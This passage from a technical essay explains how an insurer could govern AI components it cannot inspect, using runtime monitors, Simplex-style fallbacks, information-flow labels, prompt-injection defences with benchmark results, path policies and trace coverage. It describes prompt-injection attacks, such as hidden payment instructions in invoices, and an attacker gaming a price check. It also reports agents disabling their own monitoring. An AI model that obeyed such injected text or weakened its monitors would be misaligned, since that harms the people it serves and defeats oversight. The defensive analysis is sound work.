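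if p(τ) is false, then p(τσ) is false for every continuation σ

Third, every violation must show itself after a finite number of steps:

if p(σ) is false, then p(σ[..i]) is false for some i

where σ[..i] means the first i steps of σ. Computer scientists call policies that meet these conditions safety properties: some definite bad thing never happens. The monitor may also remember earlier steps, so a policy can depend on what the program has already done.

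| Policy at the insurer | Can a monitor enforce it by stopping the program? |
|---|---|
| Never pay more than $2,000 without staff approval | Yes, by refusing the payment |
| Pay every valid claim eventually | No, because however late it is, the payment could still come |
| Pay every valid claim within 30 days | No, because the monitor cannot stop time |
| Let the price tool learn nothing about injuries | Not exactly, because this depends on comparing many possible runs |

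For the last policy, the insurer can enforce a stricter rule that no injury data leaves the pipeline, though this would also block some harmless messages. A monitor that can add steps as well as stop them could help with the 30-day policy by ordering the payment on day 29.

In practice, Schneider's monitor must be able to stop the program and observe every relevant step, and the program must not be able to interfere with it. These requirements are close to those from 1972, and an organisation can meet them without solving Rice's problem.

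Part of the disagreement is about words, since McCann accepts that a monitor that can block actions works but calls it a governance boundary. Rice's theorem does not apply to that boundary because the boundary checks one requested action at a time. An ordinary gateway does the same, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer a complete redesign to a gateway with good coverage.

Content filters make mistakes because nobody has an exact definition of, for example, a misleading letter. The theorem does not explain these mistakes, since a filter that examines one finished letter does not have to predict a program's behaviour.

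Rice's theorem matters when an agent asks to run a program. The gateway cannot always work out beforehand whether the program will send data to an outsider, so it should let the program run in a sandbox and check each connection the program tries to make.

McCann works at Mashin, Inc., and the formal model is based on a system also called Mashin. The company would benefit if buyers believed that filters and monitors could never be enough, so the impossibility claim deserves more scrutiny than the description of the two boundaries.

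### What happens to data after a call

A gateway controls the call to an outside service and the result that comes back, but not what the service does with the data in between. Once the damage-assessment supplier has received the photographs, it can keep them, train a model on them or pass them to another company, and the gateway's record will show only a permitted call. Any hosted model presents the same problem, which Podala Narasimha lists as a remaining risk because an agent cannot work without sending text to the model's provider.

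The insurer can reduce what it sends. It can blur number plates and faces, remove the location data that phones store in photographs, and replace the claim number with a random reference that only the insurer can match to a driver. These steps reduce the harm from a leak, but a distinctive car or street may still identify the driver. The insurer also can't remove everything, because the supplier needs to see the damage.

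The insurer also cannot control what the outside service does elsewhere, such as ordering parts from a supplier. But if the insurer has never given the price tool a credential or a payment method, the tool has no access to the insurer's money.

### Handing control to a simpler component

Refusing an action works well when doing nothing is safe. An aircraft in flight has to keep flying, so aviation engineers also provide a replacement for the refused action. In the Simplex architecture, an advanced controller that nobody can fully verify operates the aircraft. If the aircraft approaches an unsafe state, a monitor switches control to a simpler, verified controller. Engineers call this general approach runtime assurance.

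ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2021), also known as F3269, sets out such an arrangement for drones. It applies to any "complex function" that has not gone through the usual checks for aerospace software, including machine learning and off-the-shelf products. The complex function can stay unassured, but the parts around it cannot. The insurer's pipeline can copy the same structure:

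| Part | On an aircraft | In the claims pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Machine-learning autopilot | Damage-assessment model and price tool |
| Input manager | Checks sensor data for consistency | Confirms that the photographs and estimate belong to the same claim |
| Safety monitor | Detects a coming collision | Compares the price with the driver's estimate |
| Switch | Selects which commands reach the aircraft | Selects an automatic payment or a staff decision |
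| Recovery function | Climbs away from the ground | A member of staff prices the repair |

The standard allows a person to serve as the recovery function. It also defines coverage narrowly, as the conditions in which both the monitor and the recovery function work:

system coverage = monitor coverage ∩ recovery coverage

The aircraft has no protection against a danger that the monitor detects but no recovery can fix. The handover must also happen early enough for the recovery to succeed, so the standard includes an example of timing requirements.

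The insurer's fallback also has limited capacity. Suppose its staff can price 40 repairs a day, and a faulty update makes the price tool disagree with every driver's estimate. If 1,000 claims arrive that day, the fallback that worked for single errors will fail, and drivers will wait weeks. ASTM's 2017 edition treated repeated recoveries during one flight as a possible sign that the complex function was not working properly. The insurer could similarly switch to another price tool when handovers to staff become frequent.

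Runtime assurance suits ungoverned components because it does not require access to their inner workings. *ADMITBench* (2026) describes a version called Black-Box Simplex for controllers whose internals are unavailable. In principle, a supplier could replace its model without the customer having to repeat the safety argument, since that argument concerns only the monitor and the fallback. But *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) cautions that the argument is independent of the model only under certain conditions, and that a widely used way of certifying such systems violates them. If the insurer chose its 15% tolerance by studying the price tool's current errors, its safety argument would depend on the current tool, because an updated one might make different errors that the tolerance does not fit.

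Many AI tasks lack the clear danger signs that a flight controller relies on. A monitor can calculate whether an aircraft will hit the ground, but not whether an agent has misunderstood a customer. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that designers cannot list all the possible failures of language-model agents in advance. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) uses several AI judgements to check an agent's proposed changes to cloud systems, and describes the resulting assurance as probabilistic. Such assurance can be useful, but it is weaker than a verified limit on altitude.

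A safe fallback is even harder to find. No simple, verified program can take over a half-finished negotiation with a garage. Stopping can also cause harm, for example if an agent has cancelled a driver's hire car but not yet booked the replacement. Engineers can restore a database to an earlier state, but they can't undo every action, such as sending an email. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes adapting methods like Simplex to such agents as an open question.

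An organisation can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the task. Podala Narasimha separates tools that observe, tools that propose a change and tools that act, and gives agents a way to propose every change they might otherwise make directly. The insurer's agent could draft both the cancellation of the hire car and the new booking, and a member of staff could carry them out. If the draft is wrong, staff can delete it and the driver keeps the original car. This takes longer, and it protects the driver only if staff read the drafts before approving them.

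## Tracking data that comes from ungoverned components

The gateway in the claims pipeline labels each repair price as outside data. The label is useful only if it stays attached when other software copies the price, combines it with other data or puts it in a payment order. Information-flow control is a family of methods for keeping such labels attached. Every piece of data carries a label, software works out the label of anything derived from that data, and a check compares the label with what an action requires.

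### How labels combine

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, write a label as a pair (R, t). R is the set of people or organisations that may read the data, and t is a level of trust from an ordered list, such as untrusted < trusted. When software combines data labelled (R, t) with data labelled (R′, t′), the result has the label

(R ∩ R′, min(t, t′))

When a system combines two inputs, only someone who may read both may read the result. The result is only as trusted as the less trusted input, like in the low-water-mark rule.

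Suppose the price tool returns $900, and the driver's policy has an excess of $250, the part of any repair that the driver pays. The insurer subtracts the excess from the price and owes $650.

| Data | Who may read it (R) | Trust (t) |
|---|---|---|
| Excess, $250 | Claims staff, payments team, driver, broker | Trusted |
| Repair price, $900 | Claims staff, payments team, driver, garage | Untrusted |
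| Payment, $650 | Claims staff, payments team, driver | Untrusted |

The pipeline may send the amount to the driver but not to the garage, which could use it to work out the excess. If the payment service accepts only trusted amounts, it will also reject the $650, even though that amount is correct.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes another kind of trust label, which lists everyone who could have altered the data. Combining two pieces of data merges their lists. The payment's list would include the damage-assessment supplier and the price tool's owner, so the insurer would know whom to ask about a wrong amount. The list would omit the parts catalogue unless the insurer had already discovered it.

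### Hostile text written for agents

Labels matter more when a language model reads the data. The model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text, so it may follow an instruction hidden in the data, an attack called prompt injection. For example, a criminal could add a line to a garage's invoice telling the insurer's agent to pay a different account.

People already write many prompt injection attacks aimed at AI readers. Michael Riegler and Sushant Gautam of Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory, collected 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, over 72 hours in January 2026. Their *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026) counts 506 such attacks, or about one for every 45 posts and comments. A later collection, *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026), contains 9,247 posts with prompt injection.

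Both figures count attempts, whether or not an agent obeyed. Moltbook is also unusual, since 64.1% of the archived posts concerned cryptocurrency. In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, Riegler describes humans manipulating the bots as well as bots manipulating each other. An insurer should probably expect a much lower rate in garage invoices, but it cannot assume zero.

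### One untrusted email can block everything after it

A language model can draw on anything in its context (all the text it has received so far), and nobody can tell exactly which parts influenced an answer. The safe rule is therefore to give each answer the combined label of the whole context. Once an agent has read one untrusted email, every action it proposes afterwards is untrusted. As under the low-water-mark rule, reading more data cannot restore the lost trust. *Trident* (2026), which proposes one remedy, calls this problem "label creep".

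Costa and colleagues tested this approach on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data. Against an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded. When the researchers added labels and blocked every call that broke a policy, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed far fewer tasks in runs without attacks. The last column shows their system, FIDES.

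| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The ordinary agent did well on travel because the policy let many travel tools run after the agent had read untrusted data, as long as no confidential data leaked. Paying a claim is more like the banking tasks. Under a strict policy, an agent that starts by reading the driver's form could never order the payment.

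### Keeping untrusted values away from the planner

When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the context has, FIDES keeps the data out of the context by storing it in a variable. The planner, the model that chooses the next step, sees only the variable's name. It can pass that name to another tool, and FIDES then fills in the value.

If the insurer used this method, its planner would call the price tool, receive only "price_1", and order a payment of "price_1" minus the excess. The planner would never read any instructions hidden in the tool's output. The amount would still carry its untrusted label, so the insurer could write a policy that accepts an untrusted amount but requires a trusted bank account.

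When a task requires a model to read the text, FIDES gives that work to a quarantined model, which has no tools and so cannot act on a hidden instruction. The quarantined model can summarise three emails into a new variable, and the planner can send the summary without reading it. If the planner needs to know whether an email asks for a meeting, the quarantined model can answer yes or no, and a policy may accept that answer because a single bit can hardly carry an instruction. The planner may also read a variable in full, but its context then takes on the variable's label.

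No attack on FIDES succeeded with checks on, but 21 did with checks off, so hiding the data was not enough by itself. FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks on average than the ordinary agent with checks, and 16 points more when both used o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. The tested version did not restrict the quarantined model to fixed answers such as yes or no, so the results don't measure that feature.

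CaMeL, another system from 2025, settles the whole plan before any data arrives. Girrens and Wang (2026) describe in *SPA* how one model writes a program from the user's request, while a second model with no authority reads the untrusted data. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and each tool has a policy about those records. No email, hostile or honest, can add a step to the program, so CaMeL struggles with a request such as "do what the garage's email asks", where the steps are in the email.

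### Designs from 2026

*Trident* is designed to limit how much untrusted data can influence the plan. Its planner never reads untrusted text but can send another model questions about it, each with a fixed set of possible answers. A question with *k* possible answers uses log₂ *k* bits of a budget. If the budgets for answers and for feedback add up to *b* bits, hostile data can steer the agent into at most 2ᵇ different sequences of visible steps, given the same trusted inputs and random choices.

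This limit is mathematically sound but loose. Twenty bits allow about a million sequences, and a typical run on the team's benchmark used 19 to 26 bits on answers alone. The researchers set the budgets too high to stop anything in the main experiments and attribute the results to the hidden text, the policies and human review.

That benchmark, ReplanInject, has 45 tasks, and in 43 of them the agent cannot determine the full plan until it has read the untrusted content. The table shows results with GPT-4.1 under attack. Where a system could ask a person for approval, the researchers granted every request.

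| System | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks successful | ReplanInject: tasks completed | ReplanInject: attacks successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 56.9% | 34.1% | 20.2% | 68.1% |
| CaMeL | 46.4% | 0.0% | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| FIDES | 26.8% | 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| FIDES with approvals | 46.0% | 3.1% | 36.6% | 6.5% |
| Trident with approvals | 64.0% | 0.1% | 54.2% | 4.1% |

When the researchers instead assumed a user who rejected every request that showed the attacker's action, no ReplanInject attack on Trident or FIDES succeeded. A real user would fall between these two extremes. The same team designed Trident and ReplanInject, and it tested FIDES with a different model from those Costa and colleagues used. The ranking of the systems is therefore less certain than the overall pattern, which is that systems that keep data out of the plan are very secure but can do little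 when the plan depends on the data.

In Trident's main example, which suits the claims pipeline well, an agent has to pay an invoice that arrives by email. It takes the bank account from a trusted vendor list and the amount from the email, and a policy caps the amount. The insurer could similarly take the account from the driver's policy record and accept an untrusted price up to $2,000. A false price could then cause an overpayment, but not a payment to a stranger.

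*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, a system that can ask a person to approve untrusted data instead of each action based on it. If an untrusted email lists ten jobs, FIDES may require a person to approve ten separate actions, while Prudentia can ask the person to endorse the email once, after which it counts as trusted. With the model o4-mini, Prudentia completed 73.2% of AgentDojo tasks and needed about 19 human decisions in total, while FIDES completed 75.7% and needed about 37. However, a person who endorses an email without noticing a hidden instruction has approved that instruction too. The experiment could not measure this risk because the researchers assumed that people would stop every attack.

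AgentDojo has become a weak test because newer models often ignore its planted instructions even without added defenses. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) found that four recent models resisted all 105 attacks in AgentDojo's Slack section even with the policies turned off. They therefore simulated the worst case, in which every injection works completely, by replacing the agent's task with the attacker's text.

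The ELBA system makes agents write programs in Haskell, a language that can reject a program with forbidden effects before it runs. ELBA also lowers an agent's authority to the level of any source the agent reads. It stopped all 735 simulated attacks on each model, while up to 42% succeeded without its policies. This result is better evidence than a perfect score on the original attacks, because the protection did not depend on the model recognising a trick. The agents again completed fewer tasks with the policies on, 294 to 351 of 735, compared with 494 to 558 with them off.

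Girrens and Wang address data that an agent stores for later. In their example, an agent saves an invoice on Monday that contains an attacker's account number, and on Tuesday the user asks it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". Their system, SPA, stores the invoice with its label and shows later planners only a description of it. Attacks succeeded in 0% of AgentDojo runs and 0.2% of runs on a version with several linked requests. But turning on the label checks reduced the share of tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0% on the original benchmark and from 62.5% to 35.3% on the linked version. Most of the loss came from legitimate tasks in which an important action depended on outside data. Paying a claim based on another company's price is a task of this kind.

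### APPA and tools that nobody has labelled

An organisation that adopts label tracking usually has to label every tool first or treat unlabelled tools as untrusted, which blocks a lot of work. APPA, the system of Kravchenko and colleagues, gives the output of an unlabelled tool the status "Unknown". This is not a level between trusted and untrusted. It means that nobody has yet established a label. APPA keeps a record of the form

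(L, U)

where L is the combined label of everything with a known label, and U is the set of sources that still need one.

Suppose the insurer adds a second, unlabelled price tool. An agent reads the policy record, gets a price of $900 from the new tool and drafts a payment. APPA allows all of this and adds the new tool to U. But the payment service accepts only amounts that are at least "checked", a level the insurer has placed between untrusted and trusted, so APPA now needs an actual label for the price.

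To get one, it runs a *cast*, a procedure for assigning labels that the insurer has registered in advance. This cast compares the price with the driver's repair estimate and returns "checked" if they differ by no more than 15%. Each cast also has a preset ceiling. If the cast returns the label λ, APPA accepts it only when

λ ≤ ceiling

and the new label is then L combined with λ under the usual rule. Here the ceiling is "checked".

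| What happens | APPA's response |
|---|---|
| The estimate is $950, and the cast returns "checked" | Allows the payment |
| The estimate is $400, and the cast returns "untrusted" | Refuses |
| A faulty cast returns "trusted", which is above the ceiling | Refuses |
| The estimate is missing, so the cast fails | Refuses |
| Nobody has registered a cast for this tool | Refuses |

The ceiling limits the harm from a bad cast but does not prevent it. If the cast wrongly returns "checked", the label is within the ceiling and the payment goes through. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that the method is as safe as labelling every tool in advance, but only if no cast returns a more permissive label than is correct for the data.

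APPA checks each call twice. Before the call, it works out what the label will be afterwards, and after the call, it checks what the tool returned. The early check matters for a tool that reads and sends in one step. If a single function opened a claim file and emailed it to a garage, a monitor that checked only the current label would allow the call, because the label would not show confidential data until after the file had been sent.

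When APPA refuses an action, it lists the permitted ways to proceed. The agent may be able to complete a missing step, such as recording an approval, or run a registered program that removes names from the data. It can also ask a manager for a ruling. The ruling covers one exact call, as an approval at the gateway does, and doesn't change the label.

The agent can also read untrusted data in a temporary branch. The branch starts with a copy of the conversation and the same label, because a clean label would let it pass on secrets the agent had already read without their restrictions. When the branch reads a garage's letter, for instance, only the branch's label becomes stricter. Before the branch starts, the main agent fixes the form of the answer, which can include a claim number, a yes or no for "repair finished", and a number of days from 0 to 60, but not free text. APPA discards the rest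 of the branch, so a hidden instruction in the letter never reaches the main agent. Discarding a branch does not undo its outside effects, such as an email it has sent.

The insurer could run the basic checks at its gateway. Branches also require APPA to control what text the model receives, which is possible only for the insurer's own agents, not another company's.

Kravchenko and colleagues ran 6,600 test episodes with three models. Of these, 3,600 came from AgentThreatBench, an existing set of 24 tasks with attacks such as false entries in an agent's memory. The other 3,000 came from Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office scenarios that the researchers wrote. In half the episodes, extra instructions encouraged the agent to obey commands it found in the data. The fully protected version of APPA was used in 1,320 episodes, and the rest tested other systems and weaker settings.

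No attack succeeded in the 1,320 protected episodes. APPA completed 64.2% to 76.7% of the AgentThreatBench tasks and 87% to 91% of the Bench-Corp tasks, depending on the model and instructions. It completed far fewer tasks when the agent had fewer ways forward after a refusal. With one model, APPA completed 88% of Bench-Corp tasks, but 56.5% without branches and 35% when the agent could not carry out the suggested remedies.

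FIDES did poorly in the same experiment, completing 36% to 46% of Bench-Corp tasks, with successful attacks in 26% to 35% of episodes. However, the researchers wrote the FIDES policies and left out several rules that Bench-Corp tests, such as which person may receive a document. The comparison therefore shows the value of those rules more than a weakness in FIDES.

### What zero attacks in 1,320 episodes can establish

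Attackers succeeded 432 times in the matching 1,320 episodes without protection, so weak attacks do not explain the zero. APPA clearly stops most attacks of the kind tested when its policies are correct.

A zero cannot establish that the true rate is zero. If each episode had an independent probability *p* of a successful attack, the probability of seeing none would be

(1 − p)¹³²⁰

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.23%, so on that assumption, the experiment rules out higher rates with 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who could try 1,000 times would still expect about two successes.

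But the episodes were not independent, because they used only 44 task designs, each run 30 times with different models, instructions and repetitions. In the extreme case where all 30 runs of a task were bound to end the same way, the experiment would amount to 44 observations and could rule out only rates above about 6.6%. The right figure lies between that and the one that assumes independence.

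Both figures apply only to attacks like those in the test. An attacker who knew the insurer's rules might inflate the driver's estimate and the price together, so that they are within 15% of each other when the cast compares them. Repeating the 44 tasks any number of times would not reveal that weakness.

### When the tool itself is hostile

Most of these systems treat data as untrusted but trust the tool that delivers it. Kolluri and colleagues state that FIDES, CaMeL and their own Prudentia assume that the tool software is honest and that attackers control only some of the data. APPA treats the responses of external tools as untrusted, but it relies on accurate descriptions of what each tool does, and its guarantees don't cover malformed external tools.

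*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this assumption fails when users install add-ons from open marketplaces. It cites a campaign that planted more than 1,000 malicious add-ons on one such marketplace, ClawHub, to steal passwords and cryptocurrency. A separate audit of 42,447 add-ons found at least one security vulnerability in 26.1% of them.

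For the insurer, the danger depends largely on where the tool runs. A hostile repair-price tool, which runs on its owner's machines, can return a false price or pass on the list of parts, but the insurer still labels whatever the tool returns and decides what to send it. A hostile add-on on the insurer's own computers could open claim files without making any call that the label system checks, and only a sandbox would stop it. In both cases, the insurer should assign the labels itself, because a hostile tool could label its own output as trusted.

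SPA is an exception, since Girrens and Wang allow for an attacker who controls a tool's software. Their reported attack rates are weaker evidence about this kind of attacker, because the attack they used plants instructions in data without compromising the tools. Their design also depends on the organisation setting each tool's labels and policies correctly.

### Correct labels on false or revealing data

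A price of $1,900 for a $900 repair can have the correct label at every step. It comes from outside, the right people may read it, and it is a number in the permitted range. Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge that a branch controlled by an attacker can also return any false value that the form allows. Limiting an answer to one bit doesn't solve this. If the question is whether the damage is genuine, that bit decides whether the insurer pays. The insurer therefore still needs the driver's estimate as a second source and a cap on payments.

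Text can also mislead a model without containing any instruction. Qu and colleagues give the example of a research paper that describes itself as the best in its field and so receives a better review from an AI reviewer. They define *judgment integrity* as the requirement that irrelevant additions never change a decision:

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

where J is the decision, q the user's request, d the data and δ the irrelevant addition. A driver could try the same trick with a letter calling the car "immaculate before the accident". If a model then values the car too highly, no data has gone anywhere it shouldn't. By Qu and colleagues' assessment, CaMeL fully protects against injected instructions and forbidden data flows but does nothing for judgment integrity.

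Labels can also miss what an agent's actions reveal. Suppose the insurer's agent contacts a medical assessor only when a driver is injured. Anyone who sees that contact can infer the injury, even if the message contains no medical details. Costa and colleagues accept such leaks in FIDES because preventing them would stop an agent from taking almost any visible action after reading confidential data.

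## Monitoring whole executions and intervening

To reconstruct what happened to a claim from start to finish, the insurer needs a trace of the whole run, because its gateway checks one call at a time and a label follows only one piece of data. The insurer also needs to examine the trace early enough to act.

The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) point out that a monitor can check a running system without a model of how it works, so monitoring suits components the insurer cannot inspect. But a monitor usually observes only some of the system's actions, and its verdict may be inconclusive.

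### What an outsider can observe

The insurer can record five kinds of information about the repair-price tool without any help from the tool's owner.

| Information | Example | What it may indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The list of parts that the insurer sent | Whether the tool priced the right repair |
| Outputs | A price of $900 | Whether the price is plausible |
| Timing | A reply takes four seconds instead of half a second | A new model, an extra service behind the tool or a busy server |
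| Cost | The fee per request doubles | A different model or a longer chain of suppliers |
| Later effects | The garage's final invoice is $1,300 | The price was too low |

Timing and cost are weak evidence, because several causes can produce the same change. Later effects are the best evidence of a wrong price, but the garage may not send its invoice for weeks. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) suggests watching for statistical shifts in the meantime. If staff normally correct 5% of the tool's prices and the figure rises to 12%, the insurer has a reason to investigate, although the staff may have changed rather than the tool.

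The insurer cannot observe how the tool arrived at a price, which version produced it, which other services the tool contacted or what data its owner kept. An agent's memory and the documents it retrieves may also never appear in a log. Reid and colleagues consider an agent's written reasoning one of the best available tools for understanding its decisions, but caution that the reasoning may not match the strategy the model actually follows. Another company's agent will probably not share its reasoning.

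### Joining separate records into one trace

Each component in the claims pipeline keeps its own log, and a claim number may not show which entries belong to the same run, since the same claim can pass through the pipeline several times. Engineers solve this by giving every run a trace identifier, which each component passes to the next. Each step, called a span, also gets its own identifier and records the identifier of the step that started it.

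OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, supplies the working standard for these records. Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026), in *Traccia*, explain that commercial monitoring services such as Datadog and Honeycomb already use it, and that shared names for prompts, outputs and token counts make records from different AI systems comparable. For one claim, the joined trace might look like this:

| Span | Started by | Step | Who can record it |
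|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Receive the claim | Insurer |
| 2 | 1 | Read the form and estimate | Insurer |
| 3 | 1 | Assess the photographs | Insurer, but only the request and reply |
| 4 | 1 | Price the repair | Insurer, but only the request and reply |
| 5 | 4 | Look up the parts in a catalogue | The price tool's owner |
| 6 | 1 | Apply the decision rule | Insurer |
| 7 | 6 | Pay the driver | Insurer |

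The insurer can send its trace identifier and the number of span 4 with the request. If the tool's owner passes these on and shares its own records, span 5 joins the trace. If not, that branch ends at span 4, and the insurer's own records don't show that a catalogue was involved.

When several companies agree to share records, Reid and colleagues recommend common identities for agents, a log that reveals tampering, and a signature from each company on its own part of the log. The signature stops a company from later denying that it made the record, but it does not prove that the recorded action happened.

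The content of each record matters as much as the links. Solozobov distinguishes records that let someone repeat a decision from records that let someone judge whether it was appropriate. In a fraud detection example, a model scores a transaction at 0.72, just below the 0.75 threshold for review, and the transaction later proves fraudulent. Investigators need the score, the threshold, the rules that applied and the reasons for setting the threshold there. They often find that the logs for the model and the rules were kept in different systems and formats, and that one system has already deleted its records. The insurer similarly combines the supplier's severity scores with its own decision rule.

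A complete trace of a claim also contains the driver's photographs, address and injury details. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) suggests storing the trace in two tiers. Auditors could routinely see which steps ran and the result of each check, while only people investigating an incident could open the underlying data.

### Policies that depend on the path

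Kaptein and colleagues also propose a general form for rules about whole executions. A path policy is a function

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

where A is the identity of the agent, P is the list of steps it has taken so far, s\* is the action it proposes to take next, and Σ is the organisation's shared record of relevant facts, including what other agents have done. The result is the probability that the proposed action would violate the policy. The same inputs must always give the same result, so an auditor can later reproduce the decision.

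The insurer could write this policy for payments. If A is the automatic pipeline and s\* is a payment, then π = 1 when either of these is true:

- P contains no comparison of the price with the driver's estimate since the latest price arrived.
- Σ shows that another run has already paid this claim.

Otherwise, π = 0. Now compare two runs in which the driver's estimate is $950:

| Run | Steps so far | Proposed action | π |
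|---|---|---|---|
| First | Price of $900; comparison passes | Pay | 0 |
| Second | Price of $900; comparison passes; driver adds a photograph; new price of $1,900 | Pay | 1 |

The pipeline has the same permissions in both runs. A permission list that includes payments allows the second run, and one that excludes them blocks the first. Even a $2,000 limit on each payment would not distinguish the two runs. Kaptein and colleagues therefore treat access control as a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. By their definition, a written instruction to an agent is not a policy, because it makes a violation less likely but cannot prevent one.

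An organisation usually has several policies, and Kaptein and colleagues combine them with the formula

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

which gives the probability that the action violates at least one. The formula assumes that the policies are independent. If 20 policies each return 0.05, then v = 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, and the organisation might block an action that no single policy found worrying. If many of the 20 reacted to the same fact, the true probability could be much lower. Kaptein and colleagues list such interactions as an open problem.

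A larger difficulty is that nobody yet knows how to assign most of the probabilities. One of the paper's own policies divides the sensitivity of the data an agent has read by the highest possible sensitivity. An agent that has read level 3 data on a five-level scale would score 0.6 if it tried to send a message outside. The score measures how serious a leak might be, and there is no evidence that 60% of such messages break a rule. The insurer can avoid the problem by using policies that return only 0 or 1, as Kaptein and colleagues expect the large majority of policies to do anyway.

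The paper reports no experiments, so its case for path policies rests on logic. The argument is strong on the limits of permissions but does not show how many violations a company would prevent by using them. Kaptein and Khan acknowledge that the scores indicate severity and are not calibrated probabilities. Both are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company developing a product of this kind.

The software that evaluates the policies can prevent a violation only if, like the gateway, it receives each proposed action before it happens. When another company runs the agent and shares only its logs, the insurer can use the same policies only to detect violations afterwards. Kaptein and colleagues recommend running any new policy in a mode that records its verdicts without acting on them, so that the organisation can see how much legitimate work the policy would have stopped.

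Monitors also need protection from the components they monitor. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

### Recomputing a quantity before the final action

A path policy can still give the wrong answer if it relies on a number that an earlier step has distorted. Kurady and colleagues address this with a monitor that works from the original evidence. It collects every event in a run in chronological order, rebuilds the state of the case, and applies the rules for single steps and for the whole run. The monitor may not accept a total that the workflow has calculated, or judge from part of the history when a policy concerns all of it.

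Suppose the insurer requires staff to review any claim with at least three severely damaged parts. The damage-assessment model finds two, and the decision rule sends the claim towards automatic payment. The driver then adds a photograph, and the model finds a third severely damaged part. The pipeline prices the new part but leaves the stored count at two, because the review rule has already run. Just before the payment, the monitor counts the severely damaged parts in the model's original outputs, gets three and sends the claim to staff.

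This catches errors in the order of the pipeline's steps and in its arithmetic, but not a wrong severity score from the supplier, because the recount uses the supplier's replies. To check the scores, the insurer would have to run a second model on the photographs. Kurady and colleagues warn that if the two models reason in similar ways, they may make the same mistake, and the monitor will not detect it. The same danger arises whenever a rule contains a word that needs interpreting, such as "material".

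Rereading documents can introduce new errors too. The monitor might count one loss twice because the loss has different claim numbers in two documents, or misjudge whether a date falls within a five-year limit. Rereading also takes time and storage. For a case that has passed through several summaries, checking the decision against the original submission takes nearly as much work as deciding the case without automation.

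### When the trace has gaps

A monitor that can only answer "satisfied" or "violated" has to guess when a record is missing. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026) gives a precise rule for a third answer. Consider every run that could have produced the records the monitor holds:

- If all of them break the policy, the verdict is "violated".
- If none of them does, the verdict is "satisfied".
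- If some do and some do not, the verdict is "unknown".

Losing a record can only add to the runs that are possible. If E is the full set of records, E′ is the same set with some missing, and d is the verdict, then

d(E′) is either d(E) or "unknown"

Missing records can therefore make a verdict uncertain but can never turn "violated" into "satisfied". An engineer can test a monitor for this by deleting records from old traces and checking that no verdict reverses. Many simple monitors would fail because they treat the absence of an alert as "satisfied".

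Choosing what to do after a verdict is a separate decision. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) uses four verdicts, including "presumably satisfied" and "presumably violated", and has a separate, adjustable policy decide which of them block an action. The insurer needs such a policy because some of its unknowns are permanent. It will never learn which catalogue supplied a price unless the tool's owner tells it, so a rule that blocked payments with any unknown would block every payment.

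| What the insurer does not know | Reasonable response before a payment |
|---|---|
| Which catalogue supplied the price | Pay if the price is close to the driver's estimate, and record the gap |
| Whether the pipeline compared the price with the estimate | Stop, and run the comparison |
| Whether another run has already paid the claim | Stop until the payment records are available |
| Why the price tool took four seconds | Pay, and look for a pattern later |

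The insurer should stop when the missing fact is a condition for paying and it can still find that fact. If the monitor itself fails, every verdict becomes unknown at once. Kaptein and colleagues regard blocking as the only acceptable default wherever regulations require the guarantee, so the monitor needs a backup or its failures will halt the business.

### Measuring how much the trace covers

An organisation can measure its gaps by calculating how many of its consequential actions have a complete recorded history:

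coverage = consequential actions with every required record ÷ all consequential actions

The total used to calculate coverage should come from a source outside the monitoring system. Suppose the insurer's bank statement shows 1,000 claim payments in a week. The monitoring system has traces for 980 of them, and 931 of those traces contain every required record. Coverage is 931 ÷ 1,000 = 93.1%. If the insurer had counted only payments with traces, it would have calculated 931 ÷ 980 = 95% and missed the 20 payments without one.

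An average can hide where the gaps are, so the insurer should also divide the payments by type:

| Type of payment | Payments | Complete histories | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 800 | 791 | 98.9% |
| Approved by staff | 200 | 140 | 70.0% |
| All | 1,000 | 931 | 93.1% |

The largest claims go to staff, so the insurer has the poorest records for its most expensive decisions. Claims handlers might approve some payments by email or read summaries from a tool that keeps no log.

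A history is complete only relative to a list of required records. If the insurer does not know that the price tool uses a catalogue, it will not require a record of the catalogue, and the trace will look complete without one. *Proof of Execution* (2026) points out that no procedure can always discover such undeclared dependencies from the trace alone. Coverage can therefore reach 100% while the insurer is unaware of an important component, and it can fall when the insurer learns of a new one.

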